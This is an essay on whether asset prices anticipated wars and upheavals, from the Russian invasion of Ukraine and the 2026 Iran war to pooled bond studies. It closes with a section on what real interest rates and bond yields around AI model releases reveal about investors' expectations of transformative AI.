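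On 24 February the MOEX fell by 33%. Adinarayan and Sivabalan compared 90 share indices and found only four larger one-day falls, in *The Russian stock market is experiencing the fifth worst crash in history* (2022). Russia's most heavily traded dollar bonds lost about a third of their value, according to *Investors suck nearly $200 billion out of Russian stocks during Ukraine invasion* (Ismail and Andrianova, 2022). A Ukrainian bond due in 2033 fell to 38 cents on the dollar.

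The MOEX closed at about 3,085 the day before the invasion, a little over a quarter below its October record. About half of its total fall had therefore already happened. The method used earlier for Danish bonds in 1940 implies that investors had put the chance of war at about one in two. The index regained about a fifth on 25 February, and using that day's price instead gives a chance closer to two in three. Both estimates assume that fear of war caused the whole earlier decline, although investors were also worried about inflation and rising American interest rates.

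Investors could have shared the forecasters' 89% probability of war only if they expected war to take about 30% off the October price. In that case, shares would have fallen by about 5% on the day of the invasion, but they fell by 33%. Investors must have thought war less likely than the forecasters did, or expected it to do much less damage than it did.

### What default insurance shows

The price of default insurance suggests that investors badly underestimated the damage. Just before the war, it implied a 3% chance that Russia would default within a year, and by 1 March it implied a 56% chance, according to *Russian Government Bond Market Flashes Distress* (2022) by MSCI, a company that compiles share indices.

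If investors agreed with the forecasters that war was 89% likely, they must have thought a war had only about a 3% chance of leading to default within a year. If they thought war was one-third likely, they still put that chance at no more than 9%. Yet within a week of the invasion, they thought default was more likely than not. Even someone who had judged the odds of war perfectly from the troop movements would also have needed to forecast what Western governments would do next.

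On 28 February the United States, Canada and the European Union froze the Russian reserves held in their financial institutions. Before the war, those reserves had been the main reason to expect Russia to keep paying its debts. Investors had judged whether Russia could afford to pay, but the danger was that it would be unable to send the money.

Default odds calculated from insurance prices depend on the assumed loss, as Pan and Singleton found. On 10 March, BNN Bloomberg (2022) reported a 71% chance that Russia would default within a year. Insuring $10 million of its debt for a year then cost $5.8 million upfront plus $100,000 a year. The 71% figure implies that bondholders would lose roughly four fifths of their money in a default. If they expected to lose everything, the same price would imply odds of about 59%. IFR's *Dislocation in Russian debt prices suggests CDS won't work* reports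 that insurance prices implied much higher recoveries than bond prices did, because traders feared that the insurance contracts themselves might fail.

Russia's lawyers considered blocked payments long before investors did. After being sanctioned for annexing Crimea in 2014, the government began adding a clause to its foreign bonds that let it pay in roubles if events beyond its control prevented payment in dollars or euros. Bradley, de Lira Salvatierra and colleagues describe the clause as a precaution against future sanctions.

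Bonds with and without the clause allowing payment in roubles can be compared directly, since they came from the same borrower and faced the same war. Weidemaier and Gulati (2022), in *Do Investors Really Prefer Putin’s Booby Trapped Bonds?*, found no difference in yield between the two kinds before the war, even from November to January, when Western governments were threatening sanctions. A gap opened only between 21 and 24 February. Weidemaier and Gulati had expected investors to dislike the clause, but the bonds with it became the safer ones, apparently because investors preferred payment in roubles to no payment.

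Investors more likely ignored the clause before the war than priced its possible benefit and harm to bondholders as cancelling out. The two effects are unlikely to have cancelled exactly across different bonds and currencies while the danger of sanctions was growing.

### What the owners lost

The Moscow exchange stayed shut all the following week, as the London exchange had for months in 1914. Russian shares that also traded abroad kept falling sharply, according to BOFIT's *Weekly Review 9/2022* (2022). The central bank suspended trading, doubled its interest rate to about 20% and restricted transfers of money abroad. In early March, MSCI and FTSE Russell removed Russian shares from their indices at a price of effectively zero. When share trading resumed in the second half of March, Russians could sell but most foreigners could not.

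Two people who owned the same share therefore suffered very different losses depending on their nationality. By late September the MOEX was 42% lower than at the start of the year, so a Russian investor could sell for more than half of January's price. A foreigner still owned the share but could not sell it in Moscow or take the money home.

Share prices before the war did not reflect a high probability that foreigners would lose everything if Russia invaded. On 23 February, a foreigner who expected that loss and gave invasion a 50% chance would have paid at most half of the October price, but shares traded at almost three quarters of it. Some buyers were Russians who faced a smaller loss, but foreigners did about half of the trading and many kept their shares.

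Foreigners may still have been paid for a lasting risk of this kind. At the start of 2022 Russian shares cost only 5.4 times the profits that analysts forecast for the coming year, so 100 roubles of shares was expected to earn about 18.5 roubles. If investors would have accepted 10% from the same companies in a safer country, the other 8.5 percentage points would compensate them for a total loss about once every twelve years. The gap may also reflect poor treatment of small shareholders, or profits temporarily raised by an oil boom. Either way, investors could not tell from a lasting discount when a loss was near.

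Investors kept underestimating the war after it started. Neely found in *Financial market reactions to the Russian invasion of Ukraine* (2022) that the price of wheat rose by about 14% in the week to 28 February and by 45% in the two weeks to 8 March. Russia and Ukraine are both large wheat exporters, but the price had hardly moved until the last week of February. Neely concludes that investors only partly anticipated the war and at first hoped it would end quickly.

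### The war with Iran

On Saturday 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. By 27 March oil cost 55% more than on the last trading day before the attack, and world share prices were 8% lower. BNP Paribas' *Gulf War* (2026) describes American shares as expensive before the war. Gold had risen sharply in the run-up, which might have been a sign of fear, but it fell by 15% in the first month of fighting, so investors who had bought it as protection lost money.

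Oil rose so much after the attack that its earlier price could have reflected only a fairly small chance of a war this disruptive. Suppose oil cost 100 before the attack and 155 a month later. For 100 to reflect even odds of such a war, the price without any threat of war would have had to be 45. If that price would have been 90, the implied chance of war was about 15%. Investors could still have thought a brief round of air strikes likely, since that would have disrupted the oil supply much less.

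People also bet directly on an attack through Polymarket, a website that takes cryptocurrency bets from anonymous accounts called wallets. They staked about $529 million on the date of an American strike, including roughly $90 million on a contract for 28 February. Six wallets created in February made about $1 million, according to Whale Alert's *Six wallets net ~$1M on Polymarket Iran‑strike bets* (2026). Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *From Iran to Taylor Swift* (2026) puts their profit at $1.2 million and says they were buying in the hours before the attack. The day before the attack, more than 150 people bet at least $1,000 each that the United States would strike by the end of Saturday (Muir, 2026).

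Good timing alone does not identify an insider. American forces had threatened Iran in public, and among thousands of gamblers a few will guess the right day by chance. Luck is a less likely explanation for the record of nine accounts that, ForkLog reported, had made more than $2.4 million almost entirely from bets on American military operations and had won 98% of their bets. They had also placed small losing bets on 20 February, apparently to look less suspicious. But the head of Bubblemaps, the firm that traced the accounts, said it had no evidence that the owners were soldiers or even Americans.

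Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) looked for the same pattern in every settled Polymarket question. In military markets, long shots, which are bets on outcomes priced as unlikely, won 52% of the time. Such bets should usually lose, so this win rate suggests that many of the people placing them knew more than the market did, though it doesn't show how they knew.

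Rose (2026) argues in *Did Insiders Bet on War with Iran?* that insiders are an advantage of such markets, because the people who will make something happen can forecast it best. But the benefit to everybody else may be small. In Kyle's model, an insider earns more by buying while the price is low, and so has a reason to hide among other gamblers and to wait. The new wallets and small losing bets look like attempts to hide. Insiders had weeks or months to buy before the coups of the 1950s, but the clearest suspicious trades on Iran came within about a day of the attack.

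According to the head of Bubblemaps, civilians checked the odds on Polymarket during the strikes to decide whether to spend the night in a bunker. The best-informed gamblers had an incentive to keep those odds low until they had finished buying.

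## What the cases share, and what two centuries of pooled data add

The table lists the main cases. The early move is the change in price up to the eve of the event.

| Event | Asset | Lead time | Early move | Full loss foreseen? | Market open? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Civil War, April 1861 | Enslaved people, New Orleans | 5 to 11 months | −15% | No | Yes, with few sales |
| Confederate defeat, April 1865 | Confederate gold bonds, Amsterdam | 21 months | Implied odds of victory fell from 42% to 15% | Mostly | Yes |
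| First World War, August 1914 | Austrian bonds, London | 3 weeks | −9% | No | Closed 31 July |
| Russian Revolution, March 1917 | Tsarist bonds, Paris | None | None clear | No | Yes, often with little trading |
| Second World War, September 1939 | Government bonds, Zurich | About 14 months | −8% in early 1939 | No, but by 1940 investors feared too much | Yes |
| Invasion of Denmark, April 1940 | Danish bonds, Stockholm | 7 months | −40% | About half | Yes |
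| Coup in Iran, August 1953 | Anglo-Iranian Oil shares | 2 months | +13% | Most of the gain | Yes |
| Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | American shares | None | −2.7% after Kennedy's speech | No war came | Yes |
| Allende's election, September 1970 | Shares in Santiago | Unclear | −7% to −20% | No | Barely; most shares had no buyers |
| Portuguese revolution, April 1974 | Shares in Lisbon | 5 months, but oil and interest rates explain it | Sharp fall | Unclear | Closed until 1977 |
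| Invasion of Ukraine, February 2022 | Russian shares | 4 months | −26% | No | Closed for about four weeks |
| Attack on Iran, February 2026 | Oil | Unclear | Unclear | No | Yes |

Prices moved before most of these events, but usually at least half of the change came afterwards. The coup in Iran is the exception, because the people trading early knew what was planned.

Investors had more warning before the wars of 1861, 1939 and 2022, when the danger built up in public, than in 1914. Petrograd was an exception to this pattern, because share prices there kept rising in the winter of 1916–17 even though Russia's troubles were widely known.

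Holders of Confederate and Chinese Nationalist bonds judged wars in progress better than most investors judged wars to come. Battles are public, so lenders can follow them. Buyers of Tsarist bonds in late 1919 did worse.

Investors found the size of the loss harder to foresee than the event. They greatly underestimated the damage in 1914 and 2022, and investors in Zurich overestimated it in 1940.

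Exchanges usually closed or ran out of buyers only in the country where the upheaval happened. But in 1914 the London and New York exchanges also closed, although neither Britain nor the United States was then at war.

A dozen cases are too few to establish any of these patterns, and all but one are in the table because the upheaval happened. Studies that pool hundreds of conflicts address the small sample, and a few also address the selection bias.

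### Bonds before and after the outbreak

Chadefaux (2017), in *Market anticipations of conflict onsets*, used government bond yields to estimate how likely investors thought war was before conflicts between and within states from 1816 to 2007. He found that investors tended to underestimate the risk and reacted with surprise as soon as fighting began. Wars involving democracies caused larger shocks. The forecasts did not improve over the two centuries, even though news travelled much faster by the end.

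Chadefaux points to a reason why the record might never improve. A forecast of war can change the behaviour of the people who would start it, so wars may be less likely when people predict them. In that case a list of wars that happened would consist largely of surprises, however good investors were at spotting danger.

Investors react to danger before fighting starts. Federle, Greenwood and colleagues (2026), in *Wars, threats, and the sovereign bond market* (Kiel Institute), built an index of foreign-currency bonds for more than 90 countries from over 300,000 monthly prices since 1822. A one-standard-deviation rise in war lowered returns on a globally diversified portfolio by five percentage points. Wars on a country's own soil brought sharp losses and a higher risk of default. Military threats lowered the bond prices of the threatened country but not those of the country that made the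 threat.

The possible victim's bonds are therefore the ones to watch for early warning. German bonds in early 1939 and Russian shares in early 2022 also fell, presumably because investors expected those threats to end in wars that would do the aggressor great damage. Most threats don't end that way. Federle and colleagues regard threats as a form of economic pressure, because they raise the target's borrowing costs. A government can raise those costs by bluffing, so a fall in the target's bonds may be a sensible response to a threat that nobody means to carry out.

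### How far should a price fall when fighting starts?

Rexer, Kapstein and Rivera (2023), in *Pricing Conflict Risk*, dispute the inference that markets surprised by a conflict must have misjudged its risk. They studied 313 outbreaks of violence in 44 countries between 2004 and 2020. An outbreak was either the first clash between two particular opponents, such as a government and a rebel group, or an unusually deadly clash after an unusually long peace. They compared daily prices of the country's bonds in dollars and other foreign currencies, from 30 days before each outbreak to 30 days after, with those of countries that had no outbreak in the whole period.

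Across all 313 outbreaks, bond prices hardly moved. In the 91 that involved government forces, prices fell by 1.2 points per 100 of face value within fifteen days. Fighting between armed gangs and attacks on civilians had no measurable effect, although attacks on civilians received more press coverage. Prices did not fall before the outbreak in any group.

To find out how far prices should have fallen, Rexer and colleagues built a model in which a country is either at war or at peace. The chance of war in the next year is 2.8% after a year of peace and about 83% after a year of war, so over the long run the country spends 14% of its years at war, the average in their data. In each year of war, bondholders lose 5.8% of what they are due, which is the same as the average share of national output lost in a year of conflict.

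On these figures, a typical ten-year bond is worth about 1.8 points less in a country at war than in one at peace. If investors had allowed for a 14% chance of war, the price would already have been lower by 14% of that gap, and the outbreak of war should have lowered it by the other 86%, or 1.55 points. The price actually fell by 14% of the 1.55 points on the first day, 54% by the fifth day and 76% by the fifteenth. News coverage also levelled off after about fifteen days.

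Most of the drop was therefore what well-informed investors would have produced, because a war that happens in one year out of seven is a surprise whenever it comes. Any of several mistakes could explain the missing quarter. Investors might have thought the chance of war was 35% rather than 14%, or the yearly loss 4.4% rather than 5.8%, or they might have been only 80% sure after a fortnight that a real conflict had begun. We can't tell from the price which mistake they made. The first, overestimating the danger, is the opposite of the one Chadefaux describes, and would make investors react too little when war came. Rexer and colleagues think a small underestimate of the cost is more likely, but their margin of error is wide enough that there may have been no mistake.

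The weak point is the assumption that bondholders lose the same percentage as the economy does, because they can lose far more if the government stops paying. Rexer and colleagues found that fifteen months after the outbreak of a conflict involving the state, the monthly chance that the government would miss payments and renegotiate its debts was 4 percentage points above the normal rate of about 0.5%. If the true loss was larger than 5.8%, investors underreacted by more than a quarter. The sample also leaves out the poorest countries, which cannot sell bonds abroad, and few of the conflicts in it threatened to replace the government.

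Investors distinguished the dangerous conflicts from the rest. Bonds fell by about 2 points on average when the violence was within 25 miles of the capital and by 0.5 points when it was further away. They fell by about 2.5 points after the deadliest fifth of outbreaks. In countries with a major war in each of the previous ten years, a new conflict had almost no effect, presumably because prices already reflected the risk.

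In slides on the same study, Rexer and colleagues report that bonds fell by 2.3 points less when the press had covered a conflict heavily in the month before the outbreak, as would be expected if investors had read the news and sold early. But the difference shrank to 0.9 points, too little to distinguish from chance, once they allowed for deaths, distance from the capital and the rebels' aims.

### Shares before and after the first shots

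Shares do not always fall when war begins. In *The war puzzle*, Brune, Hens and colleagues (2014) studied American share prices around the six wars since 1939 that cost the United States most. To measure how likely each war looked, they counted *New York Times* articles containing both the word "war" and the name of the country concerned. They tested the count for Iraq against two better measures, the betting contract on Saddam Hussein's removal and the journalist William Saletan's daily estimate of the chance of invasion, and found correlations of about 0.65.

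Before the invasion of Iraq, the S&P 500 fell by 1.1 points for each percentage point rise in Saletan's estimate of the chance of war. The index stood at around 850, so a rise of 10 percentage points lowered shares by about 1.3%, close to the 1.5% that Leigh and colleagues had found with the betting contract. More war news also coincided with lower share prices before the Second World War, the Vietnam War and the Gulf War of 1991.

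Shares rose once the Iraq war started. The S&P 500 averaged 46 points higher in the five weeks from 18 March 2003, two days before the invasion, than in the five weeks before. The Dow Jones index made a similar jump within days of the German invasion of Poland in 1939. But in wars that came without warning, such as Korea in 1950, shares fell at the outbreak.

Multiplying the probability of war by the expected loss cannot explain such a rise. If the chance of war goes from 95% to 100%, the price should fall a little further. Brune and colleagues considered investors' dislike of risk, their dislike of not knowing the odds, and hopes for a short war as explanations, and rejected all three. Their method does not fully rule out the last, because it compares average prices over several weeks. American troops took Baghdad within three weeks, and the rise may partly reflect that news. In September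 1939 the United States was neutral, and its manufacturers could expect orders from the countries at war.

Larger samples point the same way, but weakly. *The Economic Effects of Violent Conflict* (Guidolin and La Ferrara, 2005) used weekly prices around 112 conflicts from 1974 to 2004. The pooled conflicts had no significant effect. In individual conflicts, national share markets were more likely to show an unusual rise than an unusual fall. A later version found unusual rises in American shares in 12% of the conflicts, whereas chance would have produced unusual movements, up or down, in about 5%.

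Guidolin and La Ferrara warn that such results understate the effect of conflicts on prices when investors expected the war. If shares do regularly recover once an expected war begins, part of the earlier fall was a premium for uncertainty or an overreaction, and odds calculated from the full fall will be too high.

### What war costs lenders to the safest governments

Lenders have lost heavily even when the governments they lent to survived their wars. In *Are Government Bonds Safe in Times of War and Pandemic?*, Jiang, Lustig and colleagues (2026) calculated the returns on all the marketable debt of Britain since 1729 and of the United States since 1790. Bondholders lost an average of 14% after inflation over the first four years of the wars that brought the largest increases in military spending and of the Covid-19 pandemic, which also caused a surge in spending that taxes did not cover.

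Neither government had to default. Prices rose by 20% on average in those four years, which reduced the real value of the debt. In almost every war both governments also used financial repression, which means capping interest rates, having the central bank buy bonds, or pushing banks to hold them. Yields could then fall while inflation rose, so a low yield in wartime is poor evidence that lenders feel safe.

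The bonds also returned about 23% less than shares over the four years, according to Columbia Business School. In financial crises they did better than shares. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a Columbia professor who co-wrote the study, said that "investors are sort of getting fooled" in wars. He suggested the reason may be that wars are rare and memories short, which is the idea behind disaster myopia.

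The yearly returns partly support that view. Over the whole period, British bonds earned about 3 percentage points a year less than British shares, and American bonds about 3.5 points less than American shares. Assets that do worst in bad times normally have to offer higher returns, but investors may have accepted lower returns on government bonds because these bonds are easy to sell and hold up well in financial crises, which are more frequent than great wars.

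If one such war came every thirty years, a 14% loss each time would lower a long-term holder's return by about half a percentage point a year. A gap that small is hard to detect in two or three centuries of returns that swing by 8 or 9 points in a typical year. Both countries also ended these wars with their governments and courts intact, so the 14% measures what lenders lose when the state that owes them money survives.

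### False alarms

Historians who start from wars and look back at prices will miss the times when prices fell and no war followed. Suppose 200 international crises broke out over some long period, and 20 ended in war.

| | Prices fell beforehand | Prices did not fall |
|---|---|---|
| War came | 15 | 5 |
| No war came | 60 | 120 |

A historian of the 20 wars would find that prices fell before 15 of them. But an investor who acted on every fall would have been right in only 15 cases out of 75. Only the second figure helps somebody who is watching prices today and does not know whether a war will follow.

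The missile crisis of October 1962 was one such alarm, and the Brussels exchange had many between 1885 and 1913.

Dimson, Marsh and Staunton (2026), in *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2026*, tested whether an index of geopolitical threats predicted share returns around the world. They found no relationship a month or a year ahead, so an investor who sold shares whenever the index rose would have gained nothing on average. Threats may still have moved prices. If prices fall by the right amount as soon as a threat appears, the threat does not predict later returns. Dimson and colleagues add that the two world wars and the oil shock of 1973–74 led to three of the six worst episodes for large share markets since 1900, so ignoring geopolitics would have been expensive on a few occasions.

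In *War Discourse and Disaster Premia*, Hirshleifer, Mai and Pukthuanthong used a computer to sort seven million *New York Times* articles from 160 years into topics. They found that when war took up more of the paper, American shares afterwards beat safe investments by more than usual. The effect was small, accounting for 1.35% of the variation in later returns.

The higher returns could be fair compensation for holding shares when a disaster seemed possible, or a sign that readers were too easily frightened. Either way, selling on war news was usually a mistake for an investor in New York. It would have been a very good idea in St Petersburg, which raises the question of how much this finding depends on the country.

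### Markets that disappeared

Most long records of share prices come from countries where the exchange survived. This survivorship bias is severe for political upheavals, because they are the usual reason a record ends. *Global Stock Markets in the Twentieth Century* (Jorion and Goetzmann, 1999) covers share prices from 39 markets going back to the 1920s. From 1921 to 1996, American shares rose by 4.3% a year after inflation, the most of any country, while the median for the other countries was 0.8%. Leaving dividends aside, 100 dollars would have grown to about 2,350 in the United States and to about 180 in the median country.

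The National Bureau of Economic Research's *A Century of Global Stock Markets* (1997), a summary of an early version of the study, compares several ways of building a world index. An index that counted each market only since its last interruption returned 5.35% a year. One that included failed markets, and assumed that each lost half its value when it failed, returned 4.74%. Over 74 years, that difference leaves the first index about 50% higher than the second. The assumption of a 50% loss was generous. According to the trade publication The Investment Officer, the database behind the 2026 yearbook records total losses for Russia in 1917 and 2022, and for China in 1949.

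According to the summary, markets that closed for good had fallen by 27% in the year before, and those that later reopened had fallen by 16%. These are among the few pooled figures on how markets behaved before they disappeared. Investors seem to have sensed serious trouble, and to have worried more where the damage proved permanent. But a 27% fall is too common to serve as a warning by itself. American shares lost more than that in 1931 and in 2008, and the New York exchange carried on. Investors in a market that fell 27% and then vanished also had most of their losses still to come.

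Survivorship bias affects the other studies too. Dimson and colleagues report that shares beat every other type of asset in all 21 countries with a continuous record since 1900, a condition that excludes Russia and China. The *New York Times* has covered 160 years of war scares from a country whose exchange always reopened. Such records come from places where buying in a crisis was profitable, so they can't show that it is profitable everywhere.

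### A mistake or a low probability

Investors' surprise at one war cannot show whether they had misjudged the risk, but prices from many countries can. The table uses 100 hypothetical countries whose bonds are worth 100 in peace and 60 in war, five of which go to war within a year. It compares investors who correctly put each country's chance of war at 5% with investors who put it at 2%.

| | Chance put at 5% | Chance put at 2% |
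|---|---|---|
| Price before | 98 | 99.2 |
| Fall in the five countries at war | 38 | 39.2 |
| Rise in each of the other 95 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Average change across all 100 | 0 | −1.2 |

In the five countries at war, the two groups of investors look almost equally surprised, and no study of those five could reliably separate a fall of 38 from one of 39.2. The difference shows up in the 95 countries that stayed at peace, where only the well-informed investors earned enough to cover their losses in the wars.

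To tell whether investors misjudged the risk or were unlucky, a researcher therefore has to choose the countries before knowing what became of them, and keep those where nothing happened. Markets that closed must stay in the sample, valued at whatever investors finally recovered. The researcher can then group the bonds by the risk of war their prices implied and count how often war followed. If prices implied a 5% chance in a thousand cases and were accurate, roughly fifty wars should have followed, or somewhat fewer if investors also charged extra for bearing risk. The Kiel index, with its dated threats and monthly prices, could supply much of the data for this count.

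*Sovereign Bonds since Waterloo* (Meyer, Reinhart and Trebesch, 2019) comes closest to a complete test, by measuring what lenders earned. It uses 266,000 monthly prices of foreign-currency government bonds from up to 91 countries, traded in London and New York between 1815 and 2016. Holders earned more than 6% a year after inflation, with every default and major war included. That was 3 to 4 percentage points a year more than holders of American or British government bonds earned. If lenders had generally underestimated the dangers, they would have earned less.

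This is evidence against the idea that investors habitually overlook political risk, but it doesn't show that they priced the risk of war correctly. The returns cover both wars and defaults with ordinary financial causes, and lenders could have charged too little for the risk of war and too much for the risk of ordinary default. The returns are also compared with those on American and British bonds, which themselves lost value in wartime.

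No sample is big enough to measure the risk of the largest upheavals precisely. Two world wars broke out in the two centuries after Waterloo. At the usual 95% confidence level, that count is consistent with a true hazard of anywhere from about 0.1% to 3.6% a year. Without the risk of a world war, a perpetual bond that pays 3.5 a year might be worth 100. If a world war would halve the bond's value, its price should be about 98 at the lower hazard and 66 at the higher one. Two centuries of data are not enough to rule out either price.

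## Interest rates as a forecast of transformative AI

There is no price record for an AI takeover, so some economists have looked for signs of one in interest rates. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that people who expect to be much richer, or dead, have little reason to save. Fewer people then want to lend, so interest rates rise until enough do.

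They define transformative AI as AI that changes human life at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. They assume that it makes the world economy grow by more than 30% a year if it goes well and kills everyone if it goes badly. This leaves out a takeover in which people survive but lose their property.

The relevant rate is the real interest rate, which is what a lender earns after subtracting expected inflation. Since 1997 the American government has sold bonds called TIPS, whose payments rise with consumer prices. The yield on these bonds is therefore a real interest rate that investors set directly.

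### Why riches and extinction both raise the rate

Suppose a saver gives up one dollar of spending today and gets back 1 + r dollars next year, after inflation. The saver's impatience, p, is the extra return they want merely for waiting, and g is the yearly growth of their spending. Someone who will be richer next year gets less benefit from another dollar then, and how much less depends on s, their willingness to shift spending over time. If s is 1, doubling their spending halves the value of an extra dollar to them, and if s is one half, it cuts that value to a quarter. Finally, d is the chance that everybody dies within the year, which would make the savings useless.

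The saver has no reason to save either more or less when:

(1 + r)(1 − d) = (1 + p)(1 + g)^(1/s)

If all these numbers are small, this is very nearly:

r = p + g/s + d

The real interest rate is thus the sum of impatience, growth divided by the willingness to shift spending, and the yearly chance of extinction.

Chow and colleagues assume impatience of 1% and s equal to 1. On those assumptions, if spending grows by 2% a year and nobody fears extinction, the real rate is 3%. If everyone is sure that growth will be 30%, the real rate is 31%. Real rates on the inflation-linked bonds they studied had never gone above 5%.

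If growth stays at 2% but there is also a 2% chance of extinction each year, the rate rises from 3% to 5%. A bond that pays 100 in thirty years would fall from 41 to 23, although its issuer is as sure to pay as before if humanity survives. Larger risks require the exact formula. In the online post that first set out the argument, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish imagine a 50% chance that humanity dies out next year. A borrower would then expect to repay only half of what they owe, so they would gain by borrowing at any rate below 100%.

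As in the missile crisis, share prices may not fall when investors fear extinction, and they may rise or fall when AI goes well. The profits may go to companies that are not on the stock exchange, or a government may seize them. Faster growth can also lower share prices, because it raises the interest rate that investors use to value future profits. If p is 1% and s is one half, growth of 2% makes the real rate 5%, and a share is worth about 33 times its yearly dividend. With growth of 3%, the real rate is 7% and the share is worth 25 times its dividend.

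### Do real rates follow expected growth?

Most earlier studies of real rates took ordinary bond yields and subtracted an estimate of expected inflation based on past inflation. Such estimates can be very inaccurate when inflation is changing quickly. In September 2023 American inflation was 3.7%, but professional forecasters expected 2.7% over the following year. Chow and colleagues used yields on inflation-linked bonds instead, and for other countries they subtracted forecasters' predictions of inflation. They also adjusted for the risk of default.

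In the inflation-linked data, real rates were about 0.6 percentage points higher when forecasters expected yearly growth over the next decade to be one point higher. In the wider sample, which covers up to 89 countries, the difference was only 0.2 points. Chow and colleagues put more trust in comparing changes in growth forecasts and real rates, because errors in measuring the level of a country's real rate then matter less. In those comparisons, when expected growth rose by a point, real rates rose by 0.2 to 1 point, about half a point on average.

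Real rates therefore tend to rise with expected growth, but changes in expected growth accounted for at most a tenth of the variation in changes in real rates. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) points out that several other studies, which used shorter-term rates or other measures of inflation, found a weak or even negative relationship. No country in the data has come close to 30% growth. If the half-point rule held that far, a rise in growth from 2% to 30% would add about 14 percentage points to real rates rather than 28, still an unmistakable increase.

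### The forecast of 2023

Chow and colleagues then asked what real rates should be if investors agreed with people who expect transformative AI fairly soon. Their baseline used estimates by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, who put the chance of transformative AI arriving at 2% a year until 2030, rising to 4% a year after 2036. They assumed a 15% chance that it would cause extinction and an 85% chance that it would lead to 30% growth.

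Their model gives a 30-year real rate of 2.8% without transformative AI and 5.9% with Cotra's estimates. The table shows how much different beliefs would add to the rate.

| What investors believe | Added to the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% chance of transformative AI by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% chance by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% chance by 2043 (Cotra's estimates) | about 3 points |
| 50% chance by 2032 | 6.5 points |
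| 50% chance by 2027 | 13 points |

Whether AI turns out well or badly makes little difference to the interest rate. With Cotra's dates, the rate is 5.8% if AI is certain to go well and 6.3% if it is certain to kill everyone. A dollar paid in thirty years is worth almost nothing to the saver in either case, because the saver would either be dead or, after twenty years of 30% growth, be spending about 190 times as much as before.

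The 30-year rate therefore mainly reflects the chance that neither outcome has happened by then, which Cotra's estimates put at about 37%. If a dollar in thirty years has value in only 37% of cases, savers need a rate of about 6.3% instead of 2.8% to wait for it. The full model gives the same 6.3% when AI is certain to cause extinction once it arrives. An observer could thus infer from a high real rate that investors expected an enormous change, but not whether they expected it to be good or bad.

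The actual 30-year real rate in the United States was 1.6% at the end of 2022. It had been below zero that March, and in autumn 2021 Britain had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond with a yield of −2.4%. Chow and colleagues concluded that investors gave very low odds to transformative AI within ten years and did not seem to think it especially likely within thirty to fifty. They wrote that either such AI was a long way off or the bond market was badly wrong and investors could profit by betting against it.

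### Real yields in 2026

Real rates have risen a good deal since then. The ten-year real yield was 1.6% at the end of 2022. In late July 2026 it was 2.44%, according to Tipswatch's *10-year TIPS auction gets real yield of 2.438%* (2026). The 30-year TIPS sold on 19 February 2026 yielded 2.47%, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Auction Results* (2026). When the government sold more of the same bond on 20 August, the yield was 2.97%, the highest in nearly 25 years, according to Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026).

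If the whole rise in the 30-year yield since 2022 came from fear or hope about AI, investors would have raised their probability of extinction or extreme abundance within thirty years by about 33 percentage points. The same calculation for the ten-year yield gives a rise of about 8 percentage points within ten years. But we don't know what the rate would be without AI. If the 30-year yield would be 2.8% without AI, as the model estimates, rather than the 1.6% of 2022, the August yield implies only about a 5% chance over thirty years.

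The rise also has more ordinary explanations. Tipswatch, a website on inflation-linked bonds, attributes the 2026 increase mostly to the inflation shock from the war with Iran, together with heavier borrowing by governments and companies. An inflation shock can raise real yields because investors expect the central bank to keep interest rates high to fight it. Governments that run large deficits compete with other borrowers for savings, and may have to pay higher interest if lenders begin to doubt that they will be repaid in full.

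Companies that borrow to build for AI compete with other borrowers for savings, so AI investment could raise real rates even if investors expect nothing more than good profits. A rise caused by that borrowing would not be a forecast of 30% growth, let alone of extinction. The size of the increase between February and August also counts against AI as the main cause, because the war and oil shock in those six months could explain a half-point rise without any change in beliefs about AI.

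Halperin does not seem to think the higher rates mean that investors now expect transformative AI. In the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded at the end of March, he discussed why interest rates did not yet reflect the growth that Silicon Valley expects.

### Bond yields around AI releases

Many things affect real interest rates, so their level alone reveals little. Andrews and Farboodi therefore measured how American bond yields changed around the 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI released major models. If better AI makes investors expect great wealth or extinction sooner, yields should have risen. They fell instead, by more than a tenth of a percentage point for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

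To check whether chance could explain this, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year as in the real list. Within 15 trading days on either side, falls around the random dates were rarely as large as those around the real releases. After adjusting for the number of bonds they tested, they put the probability of such a result at about 4%. With 30 days on either side it was 13%, which is too high to rule out chance. The longer window is also of limited use for 2025, when releases came so often that every trading day fell within 30 days of one.

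They also sorted the releases using Metaculus forecasts of when general AI would arrive. The expected date moved closer around 17 releases and further away around 13. Yields fell clearly only around the 17 that seemed to bring AI nearer, which makes it harder to dismiss the result as coincidence. The pattern held when they left out any single date, including the release of GPT-4 four days after the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank. But the S&P 500 and the shares of Nvidia, which makes the chips for much of the industry, behaved almost normally. That would be odd if the same news moved government bonds.

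In the formula, a falling rate means investors expect slower growth or consider an extreme outcome less likely. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average release would have had to lower expected growth by 0.05 points a year, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, that adds up to about 1.5 points of growth or 2.9 points off the yearly chance of an extreme outcome.

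The second figure is hard to believe. For the yearly risk to fall by 2.9 points, investors must have already thought it was at least 2.9%, unless other news kept raising it between releases. But the 30-year real rate at the end of 2022 was only 1.6%, so the parts of the rate due to impatience and growth would have to sum to less than zero.

A test with pairs of bonds also counts against extinction as the whole explanation. An ordinary government bond and a TIPS that both pay out in 2045 are equally worthless if nobody is alive then, so dividing one price by the other cancels out the chance of extinction. If only fear of extinction had changed, the ratio should have stayed the same. It changed for bonds of nine years and longer, so investors must also have revised their expectations about futures in which money still matters.

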